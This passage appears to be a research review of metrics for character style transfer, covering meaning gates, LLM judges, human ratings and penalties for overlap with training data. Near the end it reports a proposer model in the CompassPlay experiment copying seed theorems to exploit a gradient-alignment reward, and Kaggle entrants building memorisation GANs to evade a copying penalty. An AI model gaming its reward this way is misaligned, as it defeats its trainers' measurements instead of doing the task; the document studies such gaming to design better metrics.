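| Retrieval | 0.770 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.407 | 58% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.740 | 0.194 | 20% |

The estimate for GLM-4.7 is fairly precise, since its pass rate must be between 19.4 and 23.6 per cent. The limits for the proposed model with DPO are much wider, from 63.2 to 90.2 per cent. Even so, the proposed model passed the gate at least two and a half times as often as GLM-4.7.

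The preference stage raised the proposed model's style score by 0.074 and lowered its meaning score by 0.019. The estimated pass rate fell from 93 to 87 per cent, so the stronger style probably made the model lose credit on some sentences. The Valid Style Score rose by only 0.022.

Retrieval's Valid Style Score rose from 0.10 in the first version to 0.407, while its raw style score fell. GLM-4.7, the strongest baseline in the first version at 0.519, was now the weakest. The characters and test sentences had both changed, so neither version gives a settled measure of what prompting or retrieval can do.

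### Why the harmonic mean hardly separates them

Zhu also reports the harmonic mean of style and meaning. On this metric, the proposed model scores 0.759 and GLM-4.7 scores 0.740, moving GLM-4.7 from last place to second.

The harmonic mean of the two average scores would be 0.748 for GLM-4.7 and 0.797 for the proposed model. Both published figures are lower, which suggests that Zhu combined the scores for each output before averaging, so corpus-level aggregation is not the problem. The sentence-level calculation that exposed the dummy system of Krishna and colleagues makes the gap between the two models smaller here. It penalises systems that do well on style in some outputs and on meaning in others, whereas GLM-4.7 had a very high style score on almost every output.

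The larger problem is the scale of the meaning score. In the first version, retrieval averaged 0.51 for meaning, although about nine in ten of its outputs failed the gate. If a sentence that has little to do with the input scores roughly 0.5, GLM-4.7's 0.614 represents much less preserved meaning than it would on a scale where such sentences scored near zero.

Suppose the meaning score is rescaled so that 0.5 counts as no preserved meaning and 1 as complete preservation. GLM-4.7's average then becomes 0.228 and the proposed model's becomes 0.756. The harmonic means of the averages become 0.37 and 0.74, which clearly separates the two systems without a gate. The choice of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows that the gate partly compensates for a meaning score that rarely goes near zero.

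### Is 0.75 the right threshold?

The meaning score comes from an embedding model called BGE-large-zh-v1.5. PaddleNLP's *bge-large-zh-v1.5*, a copy of the model's documentation, warns that similarities from BGE models tend to fall between 0.6 and 1, though version 1.5 reduces this problem. It advises users to rely on the order of the scores, not their absolute values, and to choose any cut-off from the scores in their own data, giving 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 as examples. A cut-off of 0.75 therefore has no special significance, and an evaluator would ideally choose the value by asking people which rewrites keep the meaning.

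Zhu checked whether the threshold mattered by repeating the calculation at 0.70 and 0.80. These are the first version's results for four of the systems:

| System | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.80 | Fall from 0.70 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best proposed model | 0.596 | 0.569 | 0.524 | 12% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.602 | 0.519 | 0.443 | 26% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.467 | 0.364 | 0.252 | 46% |
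| Retrieval | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 13% |

The proposed model leads GLM-4.7 by 0.050 at a threshold of 0.75 and by 0.081 at 0.80, but trails it by 0.596 to 0.602 at 0.70. The difference at 0.70 is tiny and could easily be chance, but it contradicts the claim in the text of the first version that the proposed model "maintains a clear advantage across all threshold settings". The ranking of the two best systems therefore depends on how much lost meaning the evaluator will tolerate.

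Zhu also takes the proposed model's small fall of 12 per cent as a sign that it seldom violated the meaning. But retrieval fell by only 13 per cent, even though most of its outputs failed at every threshold. The fall depends only on the outputs with meaning scores between 0.70 and 0.80, so it can be small because nearly all outputs score above that range or because nearly all score below it.

Ordinary fine-tuning lost almost half its score over the same range, so its result depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In the revised version, which used a smaller base model and different training settings, its Valid Style Score at a threshold of 0.75 was 0.537, compared with 0.364 in the first version. The first version presents the fall as a general weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, saying that it sacrifices detail for style. The revised version reports nearly the opposite, that ordinary fine-tuning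 preserves meaning well but often adds too little style.

### A prompt that asks for keywords

One example in the revised version shows what a high raw style score can conceal. The target character is Zhongli, a solemn speaker associated with the fictional country of Liyue. In the neutral input, the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training to get stronger.

In GLM-4.7's output, the speaker says that the power of the rock element needs no deliberate arrangement, and that he will go on studying alchemy to strengthen the contract with Liyue. The output drops the weekend, changes the training to alchemy, and adds the contract. Zhu traces the rock element, alchemy and the contract with Liyue to Zhongli's keyword list. This is keyword stacking, and the gate is meant to remove the credit for it.

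Retrieval also left out the weekend and added a wish to work for Liyue's future. Ordinary fine-tuning returned its input almost unchanged. The proposed model kept the whole message and added only a few small words, roughly "merely" and "that's all", which make the sentence sound more reserved.

But GLM-4.7 was partly following instructions. Its prompt contained 25 keywords, with instructions to use them and keep the original meaning. Zhongli's list includes "rock", "contract", "alchemy", "seal" and "demon god", which are hard to work into a sentence about a quiet weekend without changing its meaning. The model may not have learned from the prompt's two examples that it could leave most of the list unused. The fine-tuned models also received keywords, but they had learned from thousands of pairs how sparingly the characters use them.

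Zhu gave GLM-4.7 the keywords to make the comparison fair, since the proposed model had them too. The result therefore describes GLM-4.7 with this prompt. Running the model again with the same two examples but no keyword list would show how much of the stacking came from the instruction.

Some of the imported content may come from the model's own idea of a character. One input for Li Yunlong, a blunt soldier well known from film and television, is a criticism of someone's ability after a baseball strikeout. GLM-4.7 keeps the criticism but adds that Chinese soldiers either win or die. Zhu notes that the model's outputs for this character consistently bring in military themes, even when the input is unrelated.

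GLM-4.7's raw style score is also relevant to the idea that memorised training text inflates the score. GLM-4.7 scored 0.958 without fine-tuning on the target-style corpus, while a model trained on the corpus in the ordinary way scored 0.580. A good list of keywords and two examples were apparently enough to get a high style score, though GLM-4.7's existing knowledge of the characters may also have helped.

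### A scorer trained on the same lines

The keyword lists, training targets and style scorer all come from the same character lines. Han's study of Korean dialects also guides and scores its systems from a common source, but Han's disjointness test has no direct equivalent here because Zhu's scorer is a trained model. Zhu replies that the rewriting system did not train on the style score, that the test inputs came from elsewhere and that the character with the most training data did not do best.

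The first reply is weaker than it looks, because Zhu used "validation style metrics" to choose the final DPO model, at step 150 of training. If those metrics include the style score, the model was selected partly for that score. The preference stage also taught the model to favour outputs written with the lexical signature, which comes from the same lines as the scorer.

The comparison between characters is weak evidence, because some are probably easier to imitate than others. Ordinary fine-tuning gives Zhu's position more support, because it used the same kind of training lines as the proposed system but had a style score 0.150 lower. Training on the corpus therefore does not guarantee a high score, though it may still help.

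In the first version, Zhu removed one kind of style information at a time from the proposed model's prompt. Removing the keywords lowered the raw style score most, from 0.588 to 0.531, while removing the information about sentence structure lowered it by only 0.007. Zhu suggests that the model may have learned the structural habits during training, or that the scorer may give too much weight to catchphrases and particles and too little to syntax.

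The gate considerably reduced the effect of the keywords. Removing them lowered the Valid Style Score only from 0.439 to 0.418, partly because the outputs stayed closer to the input and more of them passed the gate. Removing the personality labels lowered it slightly more, to 0.414. In the revised version, removing the keywords and punctuation habits together lowered the score most.

### The judge and the earthquake

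Zhu also had a language model, DeepSeek V3, judge the outputs, and asked people to rate those of three systems. The judge rated how well an output kept the original intent, how coherent it was as dialogue and how well it matched the character. The human raters considered meaning, naturalness and usability. All the scales run from 1 to 5:

| System | Judge: intent | Judge: relevance | Judge: character | People: meaning | People: naturalness | People: usability |
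|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed model with DPO | 4.812 | 4.773 | 3.142 | 4.41 | 2.83 | 2.93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.202 | 3.648 | 3.799 | 4.47 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.456 | 3.932 | 4.918 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 2.81 |

The judge gave GLM-4.7 almost full marks for matching the character but took some marks off for relevance. A simple average of the judge's three ratings would still put GLM-4.7 first, with 4.44 against 4.24 for the proposed model.

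To explain the judge's generous scores, Zhu describes an output for MuICE, whose markers include a cat's "nya". The original utterance is about an earthquake in Yunnan and includes a question about whether it was frightening. The output opens with a whimper and a "nya", followed by a hope that everyone is all right, a star-shaped emoticon and a statement that MuICE is a little worried. It ends with an invitation for anyone who is scared to come and chat with her. The judge gave the output 5 for all three properties and praised it for containing no irrelevant information.

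Zhu considers this verdict wrong. The invitation is not in the input, the emoticon does not suit a disaster, and the output replaces a question about someone's fear with an offer of company. On Zhu's account, the judge treated the character's markers as proof of authenticity and missed the change in content.

The criticism of the intent rating is persuasive because the output plainly adds something. The relevance rating is easier to defend, because the judge's task included assessing coherence as dialogue, and an offer to talk is a coherent thing to say to someone frightened by an earthquake.

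Zhu presents the example as direct support for the Valid Style Score, but it is only if the output's meaning score is below 0.75. The output still mentions the earthquake, the place and the concern for others, so its embedding-based meaning score might well be above that threshold. The gate would then give the output full credit for its style, as the judge did.

The judge's ratings also conflict with the style scorer's on the small models. The judge rated ordinary fine-tuning well above the proposed model for matching the character, 3.80 to 3.14, but the style scorer put the proposed model ahead, 0.730 to 0.580. One of the two must be a poor guide to these characters' styles, and Zhu's example of a misled judge doesn't show which. The claim that the proposed method produces more style than ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on trusting the scorer.

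Human ratings of meaning agree more with the embedding than with the judge. People rated ordinary fine-tuning and the proposed model almost equally, at 4.47 and 4.41, and GLM-4.7 much lower, at 3.24. The embedding ranks the three in the same order, while the judge rated GLM-4.7 above ordinary fine-tuning for preserving intent. So the meaning score behind the gate seems to measure something that people notice. Still, people rated GLM-4.7 just above the middle of the scale, while the gate gave no credit to about four in five of its outputs.

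### What the human raters preferred

Human raters gave GLM-4.7 the highest score for naturalness, 3.02, ahead of the proposed model at 2.83 and ordinary fine-tuning at 2.60. This is surprising because GLM-4.7 was the system that stacked keywords, and Zhu defines naturalness as authentic expression "without forced catchphrases". Perhaps a large model writes such fluent Chinese that the extra keywords do not feel forced, or perhaps the worst examples in the paper are not typical of GLM-4.7's outputs.

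The proposed model scored highest for usability at 2.93, followed by GLM-4.7 at 2.81 and ordinary fine-tuning at 2.73. No system reached the middle of the scale. The proposed model led GLM-4.7 by 0.12 points, although its Valid Style Score is more than three times as high. There were 450 rated outputs, or 150 per system if Zhu divided them equally. If the ratings varied by about one point between outputs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.12, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

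Human usability ratings also order the systems differently from the Valid Style Score. People rated GLM-4.7 slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, while the Valid Style Score puts it far below, at 0.194 versus 0.537. The harmonic mean, which seemed to score GLM-4.7 too high, puts the three systems in the same order as the usability ratings. Three systems with such close ratings cannot show that the harmonic mean is the better metric, but they do suggest that people using these outputs weigh a lost detail against a lively voice, which the gate does not allow.

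That is not necessarily a fault in the gate. Someone who wants a faithful rewrite should reject GLM-4.7's sentence about alchemy however well it reads, but someone building an entertaining chatbot may prefer it to a near-copy of the input. The Valid Style Score suits the first use, and there is no evidence in the human ratings that it also predicts what the chatbot builder would choose.

In the first version's smaller human evaluation, four people familiar with anime culture rated the outputs of three models for 40 inputs, and Zhu describes their agreement as fair. The revised version used five people familiar with role-playing dialogue. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.545 and 0.608, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

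The questions also changed. In the first version, people rated the intensity of the style and considered whether an output contained the character's speech patterns, interjections or quirks of syntax. That wording encourages high ratings for visible markers. The revised version replaced it with the question about naturalness, which asks people to disapprove of forced markers. We therefore can't learn much about whether the systems improved by comparing ratings between the two versions. The revised study also lacks a human rating of how strongly each output sounds like its character, which would have been the best check on the style scorer.

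### Did the proposed model avoid memorised wording?

In the first version, Zhu says that the baselines repeat catchphrases and concludes that the proposed model "captures abstract stylistic tendencies rather than memorizing surface expressions". The evidence is a test on Frieren, a character absent from training, for whom Zhu extracted keywords and other features from just 25 lines.

Frieren's keywords include the Chinese for "just" and "nothing more". When the input was a request for company at a film, the model repeated the request and added that it was just a hobby, nothing more. Zhu treats this as a precise use of the keywords that preserves the meaning. But the remark about a hobby is a new claim, and the keywords in it came from the list in the prompt. Testing on an unseen character rules out memorisation of that character's lines during training, but the model can still succeed by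 inserting listed words into the input.

The same Chinese construction appears in the revised version's best example, where "merely" and "that's all" make Zhongli sound reserved. The model may have a stock way of making more than one character sound restrained, though two outputs from different versions of the system are very weak evidence of this. Counting repeated phrases across outputs and characters would test it.

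The repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared, might appear to reveal memorisation. Zhu set it to 1.05 and reports that values above 1.1 suppressed the keywords and made the style worse.

According to the documentation reproduced in *hf transformers repetition penalty* (wassname, 2026), a setting of 1.0 means no penalty, and for most large language models the tokens considered include the prompt. The prompt contains the keyword list and the neutral input, so the penalty discourages the model from using a keyword even once, and could make a faithful rewrite harder by discouraging words from the input. The penalty does not involve the training corpus, so a training line made of words absent from the prompt would initially escape it. The worse style at higher settings therefore shows that the model relied on words it had been given, but not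 how much it had memorised.

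## Measuring and penalising overlap with the training data

A meaning gate does not use the training text, so it gives full credit to a memorised phrase attached to the right content, as in Output 4. Overlap measures compare the output with the training text.

Models trained on a style differ widely in how much they copy. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on public-domain works in English and Dutch. Their answers had almost no verbatim overlap with the corpus before fine-tuning, but afterwards nearly all were exact or near-exact copies of the corresponding passages. In contrast, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rarely reproduced the books of individual authors after being fine-tuned on them. When it did, the researchers generated a new output and checked by hand that it contained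 no copied text. This filtering kept copied text away from the human raters, but it also means that the ratings reflect both the model and the filtering.

### Sequences, runs and nearest examples

A common measure of overlap is the share of an output's word sequences of a given length that also occur in the training data. The result depends heavily on the length chosen. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared text from models trained on Wikipedia articles with human text from the test set. In the human text, 6 per cent of two-word sequences and 31 per cent of three-word sequences did not occur in the training data, compared with 2 to 3 per cent and 17 to 22 per cent in the models' text. But for sequences of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

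Evaluators can also count the words inside copied runs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which studies models that recite copyrighted books, first marks every word in a run of at least k words that also occurs in the book. It then unmarks any wording that the model could have taken from its instructions, and keeps only the runs that still have at least k words. The score is the share of words that remain marked. Excluding wording from the instructions is useful in style transfer because a faithful rewrite has to keep some of the input's wording. If the input mentioned hoisting the sails, repeating that phrase would not be evidence of memorisation.

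The length of the longest copied run is easier to interpret, since a run of 30 words is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it doesn't count copying outside that run, so an output with ten copied phrases of four words each gets the same value as an output with one such phrase.

Another approach is to compare the output with every training example and keep the highest similarity score. One simple measure is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. It ignores word order, so it can detect a training line with its words rearranged.

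The table applies these measures to the pirate outputs, using only the training line quoted earlier, "Arr, ye scurvy dogs, hoist the sails!":

| Output | Three-word sequences copied | Words in copied runs of three or more | Longest copied run | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful rewrite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 9 | 1 word | 0.07 |
| 2. Recited line | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 7 words | 1.00 |
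| 3. Stacked keywords | 1 of 9 | 3 of 11 | 3 words | 0.50 |
| 4. Copied input with a catchphrase | 2 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 words | 0.38 |

Output 4 has the longer copied run, but Output 3 has the higher Jaccard similarity because it also uses "sails" elsewhere in the sentence. The faithful rewrite's 0.07 comes entirely from the word "the".

Small wording changes can make the first three measures miss copied text. If Output 4 ended with "Arr, ye mangy dogs!", it would have no copied three-word sequence, and its Jaccard similarity would fall to 0.29.

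Embeddings are less sensitive to such changes. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define an output's novelty as the smallest cosine distance between its embedding and that of any document in the training corpus. They first retrieve the 100 most similar passages, then compare pieces of the output with those passages in more detail. They then divide the similarity by the median for held-out human text of the same kind and length, so a result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as human writing usually is. Outputs from SmolLM, a family of small open models, scored about 1 when the models continued human documents, and were closer to the training data when the models wrote without a document to continue.

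The search required about 20 terabytes of embeddings and indexes because it covered the full pretraining data of two model families. Searching a target-style corpus of a few thousand lines would be easy. But in style transfer, a measure based on meaning could penalise a faithful rewrite because a training line was about the same thing, such as a postponed meeting. Nonsense also scores as highly novel, so in task-specific tests Davydov and colleagues scored only answers that were correct or, for rewriting, close enough to a reference.

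### The penalty applied to the pirate outputs

An evaluator can turn the count of copied words into an overlap penalty by multiplying the gated score by the share of words outside copied runs:

penalised score = gated score × (1 − words in copied runs / all words)

With the gate at 0.75 and a minimum run of three words, the pirate outputs score as follows:

| Output | Gated score | Share of words copied | Penalised score |
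|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful rewrite | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 2. Recited line | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3. Stacked keywords | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4. Copied input with a catchphrase | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The copied input with a catchphrase (Output 4) falls from 0.80 to 0.51, below the faithful rewrite at 0.65. This ranking is sensitive to the gate, the minimum run and the message length. If the gate were at 0.65, the stacked keywords would pass and score 0.655 after the penalty, beating the faithful rewrite. If the minimum run were five words, Output 4 would keep its full 0.80. A longer message would also dilute the penalty. If the style and meaning scores stayed the same, a copied message of 18 words or more followed by the same four-word catchphrase would again beat the faithful rewrite.

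The faithful rewrite could score lower with a larger training corpus. It contains the three-word phrase "So it is", which a pirate might well say often. If another training line contained the phrase, three of the rewrite's nine words would count as copied and its score would fall to 0.43, below Output 4's.

The penalty also lowers Output 4's score, but only because of the borrowed cry. It does not address the output's main fault, which is that it leaves the message in office English. If the cry were "Avast, me hearties!" and the corpus contained no such phrase, Output 4 would keep its score of 0.80.

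### When the training data are not public

A researcher who fine-tunes a model on a target-style corpus can search that corpus for overlap with the model's output, even if the pretraining data are secret. With a prompted commercial model, the researcher can search the examples in the prompt and any published text by the author or character being imitated. Neither search covers everything the model may have memorised.

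The Internet can stand in for an undisclosed training set. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the share of each output that lies within strings of at least 50 characters found verbatim online. Half of the outputs for prompts from a creative-writing forum contained no such string, but in half of the fictional travel blog posts, such strings made up more than 5 per cent of the text. The normal level of overlap therefore depends on the task. The 50-character minimum makes the method unsuitable for short dialogue. The pirate training line has only 37 characters, so Output 2 would have an overlap of zero.

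Using a substitute corpus instead of the real training data may reverse a conclusion. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the real training data of open models and found that an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B produced more new word sequences than the original version. An earlier study that used a large collection of Internet text had found that similar training made models less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the difference in reference text may explain the disagreement, though they had only one pair of models to compare.

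### An image competition with a penalty for copying

An older case from image generation shows how people respond when a ranking includes an overlap penalty. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a Kaggle competition to generate realistic pictures of dogs, with 20,579 photographs for training. The competition attracted 924 teams and more than 11,000 submissions, and the top five teams each won $2,000.

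The usual measure for such images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. A program that returns its training photographs gets a very good FID, much as a recited line gets a high style score. The organisers therefore multiplied FID by a penalty based on a memorisation distance, s:

s = average over generated images of the smallest (1 − |cosine similarity|) to any training image

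penalty = 1 / (s + ε) if s < τ, otherwise 1

adjusted score = FID × penalty

Here τ is a threshold and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If τ were 0.2, a submission with an FID of 15 and an s of 0.1 would get an adjusted score of about 150, which is ten times worse. With an s of 0.25, its score would stay at 15.

After submissions closed, the organisers set the threshold at the value that best separated some submissions they had roughly labelled as copied or legitimate. For the final ranking, they computed the scores with a different image-recognition network from the one used for the public scoreboard, so that entrants could not tune their submissions to it. The penalty still missed some copies and wrongly affected some legitimate entries, so entrants could appeal and the organisers inspected the code of the top 1,000 submissions. They estimate that the penalty made this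 review about five times faster.

Entrants found many ways to copy the training photographs. Some submitted them unchanged, or after cropping them, blending them or adding noise. Others trained a program to return a particular photograph for each input. Some used autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, to make slightly degraded copies that could avoid the penalty.

The most elaborate method was the "memorization GAN". In an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to make images that a second program, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Entrants who used this method first trained the discriminator on only the training photographs, so that it learned to recognise them. They then froze it and trained the generator to make images it would accept as real, which meant reproducing the photographs. The memorization GAN was structured like a normal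 GAN and achieved some of the best scores, and the organisers banned it only after a long debate.

Legitimate entries also posed a difficulty for the penalty. Among 500 legitimate models, the correlation between FID and memorisation distance was above 0.95, so models with better scores tended to make images closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues expected some correlation, because a good model of dogs should produce images that resemble real ones. But they also found a high correlation among the top 100 submissions, where people could barely see a difference in quality, and interpreted this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorisation.

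Without the threshold, the penalty would have applied to almost every legitimate model, and most heavily to the best ones. Style transfer has the same problem. The organisers recommend their metric for finding copies in competitions, not as a general replacement for FID.

### Combining novelty with quality

For text, Padmakumar and colleagues combine two scores by taking their harmonic mean. One is the share of an output's word sequences that do not occur in the training data, measured separately for sequences of four, five and six words. The other is a quality score from GPT-4o, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The combined score is therefore 0 if all of the output's word sequences occur in the training data or if its quality score is 0.

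The study covered five open models, with 250 prompts for each of three creative tasks. When the original OLMo-7B was asked for a line of poetry, 41 per cent of its five-word sequences were new, compared with 36 per cent for human writers, but its quality score was only 0.394, compared with 0.626. Its combined score was on average 30 per cent below the human one. The instruction-tuned version nearly matched human quality, at 0.617, and 71 per cent of its five-word sequences were new. Making the model choose less probable words raised the combined score at first, then lowered it as the text deteriorated.

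Novel wording alone is a poor sign of merit. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages by people and by language models. The writers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was rare in the training data. However, they judged only about 9 per cent of the most novel quarter to be creative, and about a quarter of the expressions they found creative were less novel than average. In text by two open models, more novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context. An overlap penalty should therefore remove credit for copying without giving extra credit for unusual wording.

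Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, apply a similar idea to computer programs:

creativity = average over solutions of (quality × novelty)

Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty is the sum of two distances from a baseline solution, one between embeddings and one based on shared four-character sequences. Like the metric J of Krishna and colleagues, the formula combines the scores for each output before averaging. Wang and colleagues' ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with one by human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the formula doesn't compare programs with the training data, so a memorised program would count as novel if it differed from the baseline.

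### Copying under a training reward

A novelty factor can also be part of a model's training reward. In one experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), a proposer model writes theorems, a solver model tries to prove them, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the proofs. The proposer starts each time from a seed, a theorem that the solver has already proved.

The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity between the gradient for the new theorem's proof and the gradient for the seed's proof. Each gradient shows how training on that proof would change the solver. This reward, called gradient alignment, is meant to identify theorems that are useful practice, but a copy of the seed also gets a high reward without giving the solver anything new to learn.

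The researchers counted a theorem as a copy if its Jaccard similarity to the seed was above 0.8. Under the alignment reward, the copy rate reached 96 per cent at iteration 75 of training. Under a reward for difficulty, it fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40. The researchers then multiplied the alignment reward by a novelty factor:

reward = gradient alignment × (1 − Jaccard similarity to the seed)

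With the novelty factor, the copy rate stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to iteration 150. The proposer might have avoided the penalty by renaming the variables in the seed, so the researchers also checked for theorems that were identical except for variable names. These made up 77.5 per cent of the theorems under the plain alignment reward and 1.0 per cent with the novelty factor.

They also tested each factor alone. The last column shows how many more theorems the solver had proved, on average, than under the difficulty reward:

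| Reward | Copy rate at iteration 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone stopped the copying but gave the worst result, because it did not reward useful theorems. The gains in the last column are small compared with the roughly 2,000 theorems the solver proved in all, and the researchers ran each method only once. Chance could easily explain differences of this size, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in copying from 96 per cent to almost nothing.

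The proposer copied from its prompt, not from its training data, so the closest parallel in style transfer is source copying. The novelty factor can be applied to the pirate outputs by comparing them with the input, "The meeting has been moved to Friday". Output 4 has a Jaccard similarity of 0.64 to the input, and the faithful rewrite has 0.45. Multiplying their gated scores by the novelty factor gives 0.29 for Output 4 and 0.35 for the faithful rewrite, which puts the faithful rewrite first whether or not Output 4's cry comes from the corpus. However, it also cuts the faithful rewrite's score by almost half for keeping words that it should keep.

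### Repetition of a system's own outputs

An evaluator who has no training data can still compare a system's new outputs with its earlier ones. Cochinescu (2026), in *Entropy in Conversational AI*, measured the style consistency and lexical novelty of a conversational agent. Style consistency is how closely each reply matches the agent's earlier replies in common function words, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Lexical novelty is the share of two-word sequences that the agent has not used before.

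Cochinescu checked the measures on an artificial text generator, in which one control agent produced only boilerplate. That agent scored a perfect 1.000 for style consistency and 0.000 for lexical novelty, while the other agents scored between 0.58 and 0.67 for consistency. A ranking by consistency alone would have put the boilerplate first. Because the generator was artificial, the scores are weak evidence about real language models.

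The same check exposed a weakness in a second novelty measure, which compares topics instead of words. The measure was intended to catch repetition, but it rated the most repetitive agent, which produced boilerplate, as the most novel. That agent scored 0.500, while no other agent scored above 0.2.

Developers also use such comparisons in training. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the lowest of three scores, so good formatting cannot make up for repetition. One of the scores falls when a reply shares too many two-character sequences with the character's earlier replies. Neither comparison can detect a system that recites a different training line each time.

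### Reworded copies

Exact matching also misses repetition with small changes. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 language models on 112 everyday writing tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. One of its four measures is how often a model begins its attempts at a task with the same five words. The measure is easy to check by hand, but it treats "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings.

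Exact matching can also flag appropriate repetition. In 474 of the 536 combinations of model and email task, the most common opening was a greeting to the person named in the task. When Roongta and colleagues removed greetings and headings, every model's repetition score fell by 1.2 to 8.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the order of the models barely changed.

*GENIE* (2026) avoids the dependence on wording by comparing answers to questions about each story. For each writing prompt, a language model generates questions about features such as plot, setting and style. Another model answers them for the story under test and for a comparison set of 3,404 stories by 21 language models. The novelty score is higher when the answers differ more, so it measures how unusual the story is relative to that set, not whether a model copied it from training data.

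To test the method, the researchers paraphrased 100 stories three times each and separately changed one feature at a time. Paraphrasing moved the GENIE score by only 0.03 standard deviations, while a new plot moved it by 0.71. On the Creativity Index, an existing measure based on word sequences, a paraphrase added more novelty (1.29 standard deviations) than a new plot did (0.93).

This robustness to paraphrase would help to detect a reworded training line. But the task in style transfer is to change the wording, and a measure that ignores most such changes can't distinguish a new pirate phrase from one with the same meaning recited from the training data, so an evaluator would need both kinds of measure.

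### Catchphrases and the authentic rate of repetition

The main objection to any overlap penalty is that catchphrases are part of a style, and real speakers repeat them. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which describes a system for imitating social media influencers, includes catchphrases in its definition of speaking style and gives repeating phrases or sentences as a sample description of a speaker. Penalising every repeated phrase would lower the score of an accurate imitation of such a speaker, and might rank the speaker's own new sentences below a blander imitation. Human raters in Jangra and de Wynter's study objected to unnecessary content borrowed from a reference text, but a catchphrase may be a necessary part of the style.

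A reasonable reply is to penalise only repetition above the rate in authentic text. The evaluator keeps some of the speaker's real sentences out of the training data, measures their overlap with the rest, and treats that level as normal:

excess = (overlap − authentic rate) / (1 − authentic rate), or 0 if this is negative

penalised score = gated score × (1 − excess)

Suppose that 25 per cent of the words in the real pirate's new lines are in runs copied from earlier lines. If "so it is" is in the corpus, the faithful rewrite has an overlap of 33 per cent, and its score rises from 0.43 under the simple penalty to 0.58. But Output 4 rises from 0.51 to 0.68 and ranks first again. Even if "so it is" is not in the corpus and the rewrite keeps its 0.65, Output 4 wins once the authentic rate is above about 22 per cent. The more a real speaker relies on stock phrases, the less this penalty lowers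 the score of a system that adds one to a copied message.

A single sentence can also exceed the average rate without being copied, so it is safer to compare whole sets of outputs. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes a test for image generators that compares training data, held-out real data and generated data. If the generated images are on average closer to the training data than the held-out images are, the model is probably copying. The same test could use sentences, with any of the distances described above.

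Authentic text used as a baseline must be absent from the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that 13.6 per cent of the documents in one standard validation set shared a sequence of 100 tokens with the corresponding training set. Text from language models looked more novel than this validation set at every sequence length, but for sequences of more than four tokens it was less novel than documents written after the training data were collected. A contaminated baseline overstates how much authentic text overlaps with the training data, which makes copying by a model look normal.

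Correcting the repetition may be harder than measuring it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) presents a method that makes a model choose less common names for its characters, who are otherwise often called Elara or Elias Thorne. It suggests the method could extend to stock phrases but does not test this. Replacing a phrase restructures the sentence, so a developer would have to recheck the quality and, in style transfer, the meaning.

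Roongta and colleagues already use a penalty of this kind for 17 words and constructions that are typical of machine-written text. Each one scores 0 at or below its rate in human writing, and the score rises steadily to 100 at three times that rate. In practice the penalty is almost all-or-nothing. Of the 64 combinations of construction and type of writing, 33 scored 0, 15 scored 100 and only one scored in between. Most of the other combinations did not occur.

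The choice of human text also matters. The models often use long dashes, which are almost absent from the reference collections, and Roongta and colleagues note that the collections' age and typography may explain part of this gap. They found almost no correlation between their overall score and votes from website visitors, but there were too few votes to judge whether the score is good.

Gupta and Ishihara come closest to testing the idea on personal style. Each of their Amazon reviewers wrote about a different product category each time, so phrases that recur across one person's reviews are more likely to be habits than product descriptions. They also chose 100 reviewers with an especially consistent style, which probably raises the human rate of repetition and makes the comparison lenient towards the models. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro copied noticeably more than the reviewers repeated themselves.

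However, they used the comparison to interpret the style scores, not to correct them. Davydov and colleagues divide by a human baseline, but they measure novelty in general rather than style. Nobody in this line of work seems to have subtracted the excess repetition from a style score and checked whether the corrected score agrees better with human judgements of style.

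## How combined metrics are gamed and how to test them

The easiest way to game a combined metric is to copy the input and add one style marker, as in Output 4. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) credits this observation to a 2020 paper by Cao and colleagues, in which the trick was to join style words to the source sentence.

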